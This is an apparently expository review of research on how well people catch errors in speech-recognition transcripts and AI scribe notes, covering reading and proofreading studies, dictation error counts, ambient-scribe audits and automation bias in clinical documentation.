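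Reading more slowly might help a little. Adults who read more slowly noticed somewhat more swapped words (a correlation of 0.34 between reading time and accuracy) and perhaps more repetitions of "the" (0.26, just short of statistical significance), but they were no better at noticing a missing "the". The children read very slowly and looked at nearly every word, but they did far worse than the adults.

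One explanation is that readers correct errors unconsciously. According to the noisy-channel theory of Edward Gibson and colleagues, a reader treats the words on the page as a possibly damaged version of what the writer meant. The reader weighs how likely a person is to mean each candidate sentence against how easily that sentence could have turned into the words on the page:

P(intended | seen) ∝ P(intended) × P(seen | intended)

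Suppose a transcript reads "the scan showed a fracture the left wrist". A reader expects the version with "of" 9,999 times in 10,000, and the writer omits "of" or the reader overlooks it once in 100 times. Each version's score is how likely the reader thinks it is, multiplied by the chance that it would produce the words the reader sees. That is about 0.9999 × 0.01, or 0.01, with "of" and about 0.0001 × 1, or 0.0001, without it. The reader therefore favours "of" by 100 to 1, understands the sentence correctly and may never notice the missing word.

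Suppose the speaker said "he has no pain" and the transcript reads "he has pain". A stranger would consider the two equally likely, so "he has pain" scores 0.5 × 1 and "he has no pain", with the "no" lost in transcription, scores 0.5 × 0.01. The theory favours accepting the false sentence, again by 100 to 1. For a clinician who is 99.9% sure the patient has no pain, "he has pain" scores 0.001 and "he has no pain" scores about 0.01. The theory then favours reading a "no" that isn't there, by 10 to 1. The same knowledge could instead make the clinician notice the contradiction, and the formula doesn't predict which will happen. All the probabilities here are invented, and applying the theory to "no" is an inference, because the experiments above tested words such as "the" and "to", whose loss rarely changes the meaning.

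Gibson and colleagues found that people who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often supplied a "to" before "the daughter". They were less willing to remove the "to" from "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", as the theory predicts if words are dropped more often than they are added. Questions such as "Did the daughter receive something?" may have prompted them to guess deliberately. But Cutter, Paterson and Filik (2024), in *Eye-movements during reading and noisy-channel inference making*, found that where people looked in similar sentences was associated with whether they inferred a missing or extra "to". Older adults made these inferences more often than younger ones. In proofreading tests, older adults find spelling errors as well as younger people do, but they miss more errors of grammar and meaning, which are the kind recognisers mostly make.

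The adults overlooked a repeated "the" more often than a missing one, which is the reverse of what the theory predicts. Huang and Staub suggest that readers may attribute the second "the" to having read the same word twice. A rival theory holds that readers recognise several words at once and sometimes lose track of their order. This can explain why people miss swapped words, but not why they miss an absent one. Huang and Staub prefer the view that people recognise words one at a time but sometimes hold two or more before fitting them into the sentence, which leaves time for the mind to correct an error before the eyes react.

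### Checking one's own words

People who dictate have an additional problem, because they already know what the text should say. *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading* (Daneman and Stainton, 1993) tested the common belief that writers are worse at proofreading their own work. Participants spent 30 minutes writing an essay about student life. Twenty minutes later, they looked for errors such as "like" for "life" in "The best part of student like is socializing." Each participant proofread one of three texts: their own essay, another participant's essay that they had first read in a correct version, or another participant's essay that they had not read before.

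Participants found the most errors in essays they had previewed, fewer in new essays, and the fewest in their own, so moderate familiarity helped. A second experiment left two weeks between writing and proofreading. Daneman and Stainton concluded from its results that the disadvantage in proofreading one's own writing probably comes from extreme familiarity, not from anything special about self-written text. This implies that the disadvantage shrinks as the memory of the wording fades. But the experiments tested only delays of 20 minutes and two weeks, so they don't show whether an hour or a night would be enough.

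Other research also finds that familiarity helps. In *Proofreading familiar text*, people found errors faster and more accurately in passages they already knew. *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool* reports that 36 people searching for a letter missed it less often in their own essays than in someone else's. Searching for a letter forces people to attend to the print, whereas people reading for sense can follow the meaning they remember. This may be why knowing a text well helps in one task and hurts in another.

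The error in "student like" resembles a recognition error because a correctly spelled word has replaced one that looks and sounds similar. Someone reading back a dictated letter after a few minutes is therefore much like the writers after 20 minutes. However, people who dictate may remember their exact wording less well than people who have spent half an hour writing. An AI scribe's note fits none of the three conditions, because the clinician knows the content but not the wording.

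Delaying a transcript check also has a drawback that the essay experiments did not measure. "Student like" is visibly wrong, so a reader who has forgotten the original can still see the error. "Take one tablet at nine" looks fine, and only someone who remembers saying "night" can tell that it is wrong. Suppose a transcript has six errors that look odd in context and four that look plausible. On the same day, the speaker catches three of the odd errors and three of the plausible ones. Two weeks later, the speaker catches five of the odd errors but only one of the plausible ones. (These detection rates are also invented.) Both checks catch six errors, but the delayed check misses three plausible errors instead of one, and later readers have no way to notice them. Waiting is a better idea when the speaker can still consult the recording.

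### How a transcript changes what people hear

Replaying the recording usually settles a doubt when the audio is clear, but speech can often be interpreted in more than one way, especially where short words are involved. Huang and Staub describe an experiment in which Laura Dilley and Mark Pitt played people sentences such as "Jill got quite mad when she heard there are birds", with no text that could mislead them. When the surrounding speech was slow compared with the part where "are" could occur, listeners often missed the word and reported "heard their birds". When the surrounding speech was fast, they often reported an "are" that the speaker had not said.

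Written text can have a stronger effect. Psychologists have shown this by distorting recorded speech until it sounds like harsh noise. People who read the words first often hear them clearly in the same recording. They feel that they are hearing better, and they do hear more accurately when the text is right.

Helen Fraser, an Australian phonetician, has studied secret recordings that police use as evidence in criminal trials. The sound is often poor, so jurors may receive a transcript. Fraser's research indicates that a wrong transcript can lead people to hear words they would not have heard unaided, while feeling confident that they are judging the sound for themselves. Telling jurors to rely on their own ears is therefore a weak safeguard against errors in the transcript.

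Someone who replays a doubtful passage while looking at the recogniser's draft is in a similar position to these jurors. Suppose a doctor says "fifty milligrams" over a noisy line and the draft reads "fifteen". If a second person hears "fifteen" without having seen the draft, that is some evidence that the draft is right. If they read the draft first, they may hear "fifteen" only because they read it. Replaying the audio with the draft in view is therefore not an independent check, and it is least reliable for unclear speech, where recognisers also make many of their errors.

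A checker could instead listen before reading and write down the doubtful words. Someone who has already read the draft can no longer do this, so a difficult passage may need a second listener. It is uncertain how often a recogniser's draft misleads people who replay the audio, because the evidence comes from police recordings and deliberately distorted speech, which are much less clear than most dictation.

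### Missing words and missing topics

A reader may recognise that a wrong word doesn't belong, but to notice missing content they have to recall it without a prompt, which is generally harder. Biro (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, suggests that this makes omissions the hardest errors for clinicians to find in an AI scribe's note, particularly if they review it after seeing several more patients. Omissions were also the most common error in the notes Biro examined. The explanation is plausible, but Biro counted errors in notes and did not test which kinds clinicians miss.

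In a listening experiment, people who had the correct sentence in front of them while they listened located 62% of deletions but only 2% of insertions. This result seems to contradict Biro's suggestion, but the two are compatible because the printed sentence removed the need for recall. Listeners could find a deletion by noticing a printed word with no matching sound. The result also shows how much a reliable reference might help. Someone checking a real transcript rarely has one, so the 62% doesn't indicate how many missing words they would notice.

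The difference between recall and recognition doesn't explain the 2%, because an inserted word is present in the sound and the listeners should have been able to recognise that it matched nothing on the page. Perhaps they followed the print and heard what it led them to expect, as Fraser's research would suggest. An extra word also has no place of its own in the printed sentence, which may have made it harder to locate.

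Some missing words are easier to notice than others. Adults could notice the gap in "jumped off swing" two-thirds of the time without knowing the original, because the phrase breaks a rule of grammar. "He has pain" is grammatical, so grammar gives no clue that a word is missing. A structured note can provide similar clues to missing topics. In one of Biro's examples, the note described an ear examination without saying which ear, and a clinician who expects every ear examination to name a side could spot this without remembering the visit. But if a patient mentions in passing that her brother died young of heart disease and the scribe leaves it out, the note may have no visible gap. A clinician who jotted down a few topics during the visit could check the note against them instead of relying on memory.

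### Three errors in one sentence

Suppose a doctor dictates, "She has no chest pain, takes hydralazine twice a day and started alendronate in March." The transcript reads, "She has chest pain, takes hydroxyzine twice a day and started Alan Janet in March."

O'Kane and colleagues found that recognisers wrote "alendronate", a drug for osteoporosis, in several ways, including "Alan Janet". This is the error a reader is most likely to catch, because two first names make no sense where a medicine should be, and a reader can notice that without remembering the dictation. The doctor who dictated it might still miss it on a quick reading, because it sounds a little like the intended word and the doctor knows which drug to expect. A colleague would probably notice the error but might not be able to work out the right drug.

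Transcribing "hydralazine" as "hydroxyzine" produces an error that is harder to catch. The names look and sound alike, and both are real drugs, but hydralazine lowers blood pressure and hydroxyzine is an antihistamine. A colleague who doesn't know the patient has no reason to question "hydroxyzine" unless the note also mentions high blood pressure. The prescriber has a better chance of noticing, because seeing the wrong name may remind them that the patient doesn't take that drug. But the prescriber also expects to see "hydralazine", and the names share enough letters that a quick glance can confirm that expectation.

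The missing "no" is probably the hardest error for anyone other than the doctor to catch, since "she has chest pain" is grammatical, common in medical notes and consistent with the rest of the sentence. The doctor could recognise the statement as false, which is easier than noticing that a topic is missing, but a doctor who is certain that the patient has no chest pain may also read the "no" into the sentence. Nobody appears to have tested these errors together, so this ranking is a prediction from the reading research. If the prediction is right, the easiest error to catch, a prescription for "Alan Janet", is also the least dangerous of the three because few people would act on it.

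## Errors left in dictated medical notes after signing

The most detailed counts of errors that remain after a human check come from medical dictation, which long predates AI scribes. It has two common workflows. In back-end speech recognition, the doctor records a dictation, software transcribes it, a professional transcriptionist corrects the transcript, and the doctor reviews and signs it. In front-end recognition, the doctor dictates straight into the patient's electronic record and is the only person who checks the text.

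### Three versions of 217 notes

In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) followed a random sample of 217 notes through the first workflow. In 2016, 144 doctors at two American health organisations had dictated these discharge summaries, office notes and operative notes, which averaged 507 words. A student replayed each recording at different speeds and wrote a reference transcript. Two annotators then marked the errors in the recogniser's draft, the transcriptionist's version and the signed note.

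Two practising doctors judged which errors were clinically significant. An error qualified if it could plausibly change how someone interprets the note and so affect the patient's care, directly or through billing or a lawsuit. One example was "verapamil", a heart drug, in place of "Rapamune", which prevents transplant rejection.

| Version | Errors | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
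|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's draft | 8,161 | 7.4 | 468 | 138 |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 0.4 | 41 | 32 |
| Signed by the doctor | 328 | 0.3 | 21 | 17 |

The first row describes a product from 2016 and is now mainly of historical interest. The other two rows show what people did with its output. Transcriptionists removed 94% of all errors and 91% of the significant ones. Of the errors that remained, 133 of 461 (29%) were gone by the time the notes were signed, including 20 of the 41 significant ones (49%).

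Summaries of the study often merge the transcriptionist's editing with the doctor's review. The abstract of *NLP to Improve Accuracy and Quality of Dictated Medical Documents*, Zhou's final report on the wider project, gives only the combined fall in the error rate, from 7.4% to 0.3%. The transcriptionist's editing accounted for 98% of that fall, and doctors removed fewer than a third of the errors that reached them. A reader who sees only the combined figure could wrongly conclude that doctors who check a draft remove 96% of its errors.

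Even the 29% and 49% are not pure detection rates. Doctors added information to 59 notes and deleted some from 37, so a few errors may have disappeared only because the doctor cut the passage for another reason. The paper also gives two counts of the errors in office notes after the transcriptionist's work, 239 in one table and 128 in another. Only 128 fits the total of 461. With 239, the total would be 572, and signing would appear to have removed 43% of the errors.

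The reference transcripts also had a weakness, because the students used the transcriptionist's version as a guide while they listened. Fraser's work on police recordings suggests that this could have led them to hear some of the transcriptionist's mistakes as correct. If so, the study undercounted the errors in the later versions.

Some kinds of error were much more likely than others to disappear at signing. Nonsense substitutions fell by 61% (from 31 to 12), but deletions fell by only 24% (from 174 to 133) and insertions by 18% (from 99 to 81). This fits the reading research, in which people notice text that makes no sense more easily than a missing small word. Errors in medication names and doses fell from 15 to 6, but errors in diagnoses fell only from 21 to 18, and errors in physical examination findings stayed at 15. Doctors may check drugs with special care, although these numbers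 are too small to confirm this.

### An order for oxycodone

One error in the study went uncorrected at every stage. A doctor dictated an order for 5 mg of oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, by mouth every four hours "PRN for pain". PRN means "as needed". The recogniser left out "PRN", the transcriptionist did not restore it, and the doctor signed an order for 5 mg every four hours "for pain".

The dictated order lets the patient take a dose when the pain requires one. The signed version calls for six doses a day, 30 mg in total, whether or not the patient is in pain. It looks normal because doctors also prescribe painkillers at fixed times. The words "for pain" may have helped hide the error, since a doctor who meant "as needed" could easily read that meaning into them. The transcriptionist had a better chance of noticing because they could compare the text with the recording, but they would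 have had to hear three quickly spoken letters in the middle of a routine order.

### How much one reader catches

The annotators' own misses give some idea of how many errors a single checker would overlook. Zhou and colleagues compared the two annotators' work on 33 notes and report that each missed an average of 21.7% of the errors the other found. The true figure may be higher. Of the 329 errors found, 171 were found by both annotators and 158 by only one. If the annotators found equal numbers, each found 250 and missed 79 of the other's 250, or about 32%. Most of the errors that only one annotator found were minor changes to ordinary English words, but 32 involved clinical information.

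These trained reviewers were assigned to find errors and had a reference transcript. A doctor checking a note from memory between patients will probably miss more.

The transcriptionists were correcting raw drafts, which contained many gross errors, so their 94% does not contradict this. In one draft, "follow up in 3 to 5 d" had become "neck veins are evaluated". Of the 33 notes in the annotators' comparison, 26 had already been through a transcriptionist, who had left mainly the subtler errors. The doctors also received these edited notes, so their 29% is not directly comparable with the transcriptionists' 94%.

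Zhou's team tried to build software to detect these errors. Their best version used a statistical language model to flag sentences with unlikely word sequences. In a test on 598 sentences, 293 of which contained errors, it flagged 93% of the faulty sentences, and 72% of its flags were correct. A second method looked for words that did not fit the subject of the whole note, such as "Lasix", a diuretic, in place of "lithium" in a note about a patient with bipolar disorder. It found only 23% of the faulty sentences. Like human readers, the software often missed errors that make sense locally.

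The first method would also raise far more false alarms in everyday use than in the test, where about half the sentences contained errors. Its results imply that it flagged about 35% of the correct sentences. If 50 of 1,000 sentences contained errors, it would flag about 47 of those and 330 correct ones, so only one flag in eight would be right.

### When the doctor is the only checker

By the end of the project in 2019, direct dictation had become the main form of speech recognition at both organisations, so their doctors no longer had the transcriptionists who had made nearly all the corrections.

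Zhou's team studied this second workflow by filming ten doctors as they dictated notes about fictional patients. The recogniser made 63 errors, and the doctors corrected 37 of them (59%), including all eight in medical terms. The 26 errors they left were in non-medical words and punctuation, including pronouns, articles and negations. Some of these, such as a wrong pronoun, may only look careless, but a wrong negation can reverse a finding.

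The same doctors' typed notes had more uncorrected errors than their dictated ones (57 against 30), although the difference was not statistically significant. Two larger experiments found more errors with speech recognition than with typing. In *Efficiency and safety of speech recognition for documentation* (2017), Hodgson, Magrabi and Coiera gave 35 emergency clinicians standard tasks in a commercial record system, such as recording an assessment or writing a discharge note. Each clinician did some tasks by keyboard and mouse and others by speech. The researchers then fixed many of the technical faults they had found and repeated the experiment (*Evaluating the Efficiency and Safety of Speech Recognition*, 2018).

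| Experiment | Errors with keyboard and mouse | Errors with speech | Potentially major harm, keyboard and mouse | Potentially major harm, speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (2015) | 32 | 138 | 13 | 50 |
| Second (2016) | 26 | 137 | 9 | 43 |

These counts leave out minor typographical errors, which is probably one reason typing did better here than in Zhou's simulation. Speech also took 18% longer than typing across all tasks in the first experiment and 17% longer on complex tasks in the second, with no difference on simple ones.

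The result is more convincing because it held after the repairs, but it does not measure how well clinicians check text. Hodgson and colleagues attributed 92 of the speech errors in the first experiment and 98 in the second to technology, which covers hardware, software and the link between the recogniser and the record system. They had also seen commands that stopped halfway and text that landed in the wrong field. Their error types include misrecognised words that the user corrected, so the totals apparently include errors that did not remain in the record.

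Foster Goss and colleagues examined a random sample of 100 finished notes that emergency doctors had dictated with speech recognition during ordinary work. According to KevinMD (2016), a physicians' blog, they found 128 errors, and 71 of the notes had at least one. They judged that 15 of those 71 contained a critical error that could affect care. Some errors should have been obvious to anyone who read the note, such as "patient up been admitted for stable gait." The sample doesn't show how many errors the doctors had already corrected, so the share they caught is unknown. The 71% is the share of notes with at least one error. Atiku and colleagues list it as a word error rate, but most words were right, since there were only 128 errors in 100 notes.

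The other study concerned radiology, where doctors have long dictated their reports. Basma and colleagues, cited by Zhou and colleagues, compared breast imaging reports and found major errors in 23% of those made with speech recognition, against 4% of those made with conventional dictation and transcription. After adjustment for other differences, the speech recognition reports were eight times as likely to contain a major error. In conventional transcription, a person listens to the dictation and types it, so the difference may reflect the loss of this second listener as much as any failure by the radiologists. *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining* notes that recognisers have improved over the years but that finding their errors still depends solely on proofreading.

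### Current recognisers

Recent studies mostly measure errors in the recogniser's draft. Atiku and colleagues cite a 2025 review in which word error rates ranged from 0.1% for dictation in controlled conditions to more than 50% for conversations between several people. In the 2025 dental test by O'Kane and colleagues, the best system had a median error rate of 3.7%, half the rate in the 2016 drafts. Much less is known about the errors that remain after a doctor has checked a current product's output, and Atiku and colleagues urge researchers to measure them.

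By a rough calculation, a recogniser needs a word error rate of about 0.7% or lower to replace a transcriptionist. The signed notes of 2016 contained an average of 1.5 errors each. If doctors working alone correct 59% of errors, as the ten in Zhou's simulation did, a 507-word draft with about four errors would have the same number left after signing. At a word error rate of 3.7%, the draft would contain 19 errors and the signed note about eight. The best results in the 2025 review meet the 0.7% standard, but the best system in the dental test does not.

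The 59% may not hold for current products. In 2016, doctors were best at removing nonsense and caught plausible wrong words and missing small words less often. Newer recognisers that rely heavily on language models probably produce less nonsense, so the other two kinds would make up a larger share of the errors.

### Haste or trust in the machine

Doctors who sign notes containing errors may trust the recogniser too much, or they may have no time to read. The clearest sign of hurried review comes from the 2016 notes. When a transcriptionist couldn't make out a word, they typed a row of question marks for the doctor to replace. Sixteen signed notes (7.4%) still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Automation bias explains this poorly, because question marks give the doctor no machine-generated text to accept. Zhou and colleagues took the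 remaining marks as evidence that some doctors hardly review their notes, and questioned whether they have enough time to do so.

Some of these doctors may have seen the blank and been unable to remember the word. Doctors signed half the notes more than 23 hours after the transcriptionist returned them, and one after 146 days. This interval, labelled "physician review time" in the study, includes the time the note sat unread. Nobody recorded how long the doctors spent reading, which would be the most direct evidence of haste.

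The transcriptionist workflow also provides weak evidence about trust in machines. Doctors knew that a professional had already corrected the text, so any excessive trust may have been in that person.

Direct dictation is a better test, but the evidence from it is mixed. The ten doctors in Zhou's simulation corrected 73% of the errors in their dictated notes, including their own slips, and 92% of those in their typed notes. Many of the typing errors were small typos, so the comparison is not a fair test of whether the doctors were less vigilant with the machine's words.

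The doctors may have been watching for the wrong errors. In later interviews, eight of the ten said that the recogniser often got names wrong and six mentioned medicines, but only four mentioned pronouns. In the videos, the most common errors were in short words such as pronouns and articles, which made up 20 of the 63 errors. Someone who checks the drug names and skims the other words is relying on the recogniser to get those words right, which is compatible with automation bias. But it is also a sensible way to use limited time, and short words are hard to proofread in any text.

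An Iranian study suggests that people can catch far more errors when asked to look for them. In *Evaluation and comparison of errors on nursing notes*, Peivandi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2022) had 70 nurses dictate admission notes with two Persian speech recognisers, then asked them to review the text and correct any errors. The average number of errors per note fell from 6.8 to 0.35 with one recogniser (about 95%) and from 4.6 to 0.12 with the other (about 97%). The nurses, who were checking fresh dictation during a study and had no transcriptionist, did much better than the American doctors had done with edited notes.

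The errors in the nurses' notes were probably easier to find. The researchers had added medical words to two general-purpose recognisers, and some of the errors were words left out when the internet connection slowed. A researcher identified the errors and a nurse confirmed them, apparently by reading the notes without a recording. If an error read naturally and every reader missed it, it would not be counted, and the nurses' correction rate would look too high. Every nurse was asked to review, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the request.

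## Reviewing notes written by ambient AI scribes

An ambient AI scribe's note is a summary, so a doctor reviewing it cannot compare it line by line with words they chose themselves, as they could with a dictated letter. They usually check it against their memory of the visit.

Reviewers also have no single correct note to compare the draft with. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review by the team behind the dental dictation test, reports that only 35.8% of statements were consistent when different scribes documented the same encounter. Some of this variation is harmless, since two doctors would also write different notes. But it means reviewers expect unfamiliar wording and can't treat it as a sign of an error.

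### One drug name from speech to note

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, describes a note that recorded Cetraben, a skin cream, as cetirizine, an oral antihistamine. The paper does not report which step failed, but two explanations are likely. Suppose the doctor said, "I'll give you some Cetraben for the dry patches, and you can put it on as often as you like."

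The recogniser may have replaced the rare brand name with a more common drug, much as the dental systems replaced "unerupted" with "uninterrupted". The transcript would then read "some cetirizine for the dry patches, and you can put it on as often as you like". A reader would have a good chance of noticing the error, because cetirizine tablets aren't applied to the skin. Alternatively, the recogniser may have written nonsense, such as "some set her Ben", and the language model that drafts the note may have replaced it with a real medicine.

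Either way, the note might read "Dry, itchy skin. Prescribed cetirizine." It no longer contains the nonsense or the odd instruction, and the drug suits the complaint because antihistamines can relieve itching. To catch the error from the note alone, the doctor has to remember which product they chose, and the two names begin with the same three letters.

Scribes can also make errors when the recogniser has transcribed every word correctly. In one consultation in the audit, the clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but two of the scribes recorded the splint as applied. Two scribes also included physical examination findings in notes of telephone consultations, where no examination could have taken place. The splint error is probably harder to notice, because the clinician did mention a splint and may find the statement familiar.

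### How often drafts are wrong

The University of California, Davis, tested an ambient AI scribe in its clinics in July and August 2024. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) report that 31 doctors used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts for errors.

| Error in the draft | Share of the 356 drafts | Example |
|---|---|---|
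| Left-out content | 18.0% | A discussion of home safety and assisted living |
| Hallucination | 11.5% | A statement that the patient has diabetes |
| Something said in the visit but recorded wrongly | 9.3% | A spouse's anxiety medicine listed as the patient's |
| Biased wording or content | 1.1% | |

The doctors also each used their own judgement to rate how much harm an error could do if nobody corrected it, on a scale from 0 to 5. About a third of the drafts (32%) had an error rated 1 or higher, and 5.3% had one rated 4 or 5, meaning a risk of serious harm. One of the most serious errors was an incorrect instruction to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. Electrocardiogram results recorded as those of an echocardiogram, a different heart test, received only a 2.

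These figures count only the errors that doctors noticed, so the true rates are probably higher. The doctors began rating a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, and if they relied on memory, they probably overlooked omissions most often. But they had volunteered to look for errors, so a doctor finishing an ordinary clinic may notice fewer. Taylor and colleagues suggest that future studies compare drafts with recorded transcripts.

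Biro and his colleagues found more errors in a smaller test. Medical residents and researchers read scripts based on 11 real visits aloud to two commercial scribes, and the residents then checked the drafts for errors. They found 127 errors, spread across 31 of the 44 drafts (70%). Omissions made up 83% of the errors from one product and 54% from the other. Having just read the dialogue aloud may have helped the residents notice what was missing, but the products and the standard for an error also differed from those at Davis.

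### An audit with four answers

The audit by Fox and colleagues shows how much the standard matters. They ran the same 142 consultations through three scribes in June and August 2026, which produced 565 notes. None of the consultations involved real patients: 57 were recorded British consultations with actors, 45 were simulated American visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. Claude Opus 5 compared each note with the transcript and flagged possible errors. Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute the 5,898 possible errors that Opus 5 had rated important enough, and a third model decided the cases on which they disagreed. This left 618 findings, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one.

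The researchers then took a sample of 115 notes, with 1,295 possible errors, and compared the results under four standards. Under the strict standard, the models had to reject a possible error if they could defensibly do so. Under the lenient one, they had to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

| Standard | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
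|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, strict | 121 | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 230 | 54.8% |
| Both models and the tiebreaker, strict | 134 | 27.8% |
| Opus 5, lenient | 1,023 | 96.5% |

All four cases used the same notes, so a scribe's error rate means little without the standard used to count errors. The strict figure is closer to the rate of errors that could matter clinically, while the lenient one indicates how many notes a careful reader would want to change at all.

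Composo, which builds evaluation tools commercially, carried out the audit, so it has an interest in showing that scribes make many errors and that buyers need better ways to evaluate them. It used none of its own products in the measurements and published its prompts and findings, so others can repeat the method. But it withheld the notes and the names of the scribes, so nobody else can check the figures for each product.

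The scribes in this design had no patient records, which probably raised the rate. They often invented a patient's name or sex, or turned "yesterday" into a calendar date. One gave the name "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug, to a patient whose name was inaudible. Without these two kinds of error, the share of notes with a finding falls from 31.3% to 24.8%. A hospital system that supplies the patient's details would prevent some of these errors. It probably wouldn't have prevented the error in a consultation about chest pain, where the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. That could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

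Two clinicians, one an author and the other independent, checked small samples of the results without knowing which possible errors the models had upheld. Between them they accepted 32 of 33 upheld findings, but also all 13 that the models had rejected. The researchers acknowledge that this could mean either that nearly all the flagged errors were real or that clinicians tend to agree with whatever a system flags. The second would be a form of automation bias in the audit itself.

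Rates per sentence can make the problem look smaller than rates per note. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study in which doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes and classed 44% of the hallucinations as major. If each sentence in a 40-sentence note independently carried that risk, the chance of at least one hallucination would be 1 − 0.9853⁴⁰, or about 45%, and the chance of a major one would be about 23%. In practice hallucinations tend to cluster, which would lower the share of affected notes.

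Doctors' own notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a study by employees of a scribe vendor in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physician-written notes of the same visits, so only part of the AI notes' error rate is due to using the scribe. But a doctor may sign an AI draft without reading every statement in it, while writing a note at least requires thinking about each one.

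### What clinicians change and report

At Davis, the scribe's vendor measured how much doctors had edited 960 of the notes. Doctors edited a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. These figures don't measure how many errors doctors caught, and Taylor and colleagues did not link the edits to the errors that doctors had reported.

Doctors may have left the 143 notes unedited because they reviewed them carelessly or because the drafts were good. If they signed the notes without reading them, and errors were as common as in the rated drafts, about 46 notes contained an error, and about eight of those contained a serious one. If they read every note and found nothing to correct, there may have been almost no errors. About two-thirds of the rated drafts had no error above the lowest rating, so there were more than enough good drafts to account for all the unedited notes.

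Heavy editing is just as hard to interpret. The ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words in their notes, about four times as much as the family doctors, yet they reported no errors in any of the 26 drafts they rated. The simplest explanation is that they were changing the style or adding material, although there were only three of them and the notes they edited were not necessarily the ones they rated. Individual doctors' average edit rates ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, which is also more likely to reflect preferences than differences in the number of errors.

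Users don't report most errors. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, analysed comments that doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, had sent through a scribe app. The doctors sent 467 comments over 50,123 visits, and 415 of the 470 doctors sent none. If 5.3% of the San Francisco drafts had a serious error, as at Davis, which used the same product (Abridge), there would have been about 2,650 such drafts, nearly six times the number of comments on all subjects. Doctors may have corrected many of them without reporting the errors.

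The comments are more useful as examples of what goes wrong than as counts. After the researchers removed comments unrelated to safety, the largest group, 18.5% of the remainder, concerned medicines, including misspelled names, wrong doses and unclear instructions for reducing a dose gradually. The second largest group concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist sent so many comments. A hospital that used these counts to decide where its scribe performs worst would partly be measuring how readily each doctor sends comments.

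In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 staff at a large hospital in Timișoara, Romania, of whom 56 used generative AI for documentation at least once a week. Most of these 56 used ChatGPT, typically for referral letters and discharge summaries, so the survey is about AI-drafted documents in general and not ambient scribes. They said they checked an average of 70.3% of the outputs line by line before adding them to the record, and 64.3% had come across an error that could have affected a patient.

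People who trusted AI more checked a smaller share of its output (a rank correlation of −0.31). Automation bias would predict this, but the correlation is modest and the cause could run either way. Trust may lead people to check less, but people who check less also find fewer errors and so have less reason to lose trust. The figures are also self-reported, and people probably overstate how carefully they check.

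### Do reviewers catch the errors?

O'Kane and colleagues write that human review makes a meaningful difference, and cite a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. These percentages match those in the dictation study by Zhou and colleagues, in which transcriptionists made most of the corrections before the doctors saw the notes. Ambient scribes usually have no transcriptionist, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a doctor working alone would check an ambient scribe's drafts.

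The best way to test whether review works is to plant known errors in drafts and count how many of them reviewers correct. None of the scribe studies described here did this. Fox and colleagues measured only what the scribes wrote, so they are inferring from what the errors look like when they say that fluent errors survive review. They say the obvious next step is to study which errors clinicians catch at a realistic reading speed.

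Biro and colleagues have shown that such experiments are feasible by running one with AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Replies are easier to check in one respect, because the doctor can reread the patient's message, but the doctor may not know the patient or may have to look up the facts. Doctors also seem to use these drafts differently from scribes' notes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that doctors in real-world pilots used few of the drafts, and that nearly all needed editing before sending.

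A South Korean study included a small test of whether doctors notice errors in AI drafts. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) had six emergency doctors write discharge notes for 50 past cases and then, after an hour's break, edit AI drafts for the same cases. One of the 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, an error the researchers had not planted. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced.

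This is encouraging, but the result comes from one error and six doctors. Even if the doctors were typical and decided independently, five out of six is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between 36% and 99.6% (the 95% confidence interval). The error was also fairly easy to notice, since a splint is a physical treatment with a clear place in the record. The doctors could consult the written records the software had worked from, and they had already written their own note on each case. A doctor reviewing a scribe's draft has not normally written a note first, and may have only memory to check the draft against.

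The drafts also left something out in six of the 50 cases. The doctors had omitted the same item in 21 of the 36 notes they wrote by hand for those cases, so many of the missing details were probably unimportant. The study does not report how often the doctors restored them when they edited the drafts.

Editing did not clearly make the notes more accurate. Three other doctors rated the edited notes slightly lower than the untouched drafts for correctness (4.38 against 4.45 out of 5) and completeness (4.23 against 4.34), though these differences were no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted only the first rating of each draft. The doctors who edited the drafts may have mainly been shortening them, since the edited notes were more concise and took a median of 32 seconds to finish, compared with 69.5 seconds for notes the doctors wrote themselves.

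Omissions may be hard to detect even for a reviewer who doesn't rely on memory. In a companion study, Fox's team gave AI models the transcript as well as the note. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5, the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 at distinguishing notes with added or altered content from clean ones, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when content was missing. A transcript removes the need to remember the visit, but the reviewer still has to decide what belongs in the note. The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with something missing.

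### Visits in a language the clinician doesn't speak

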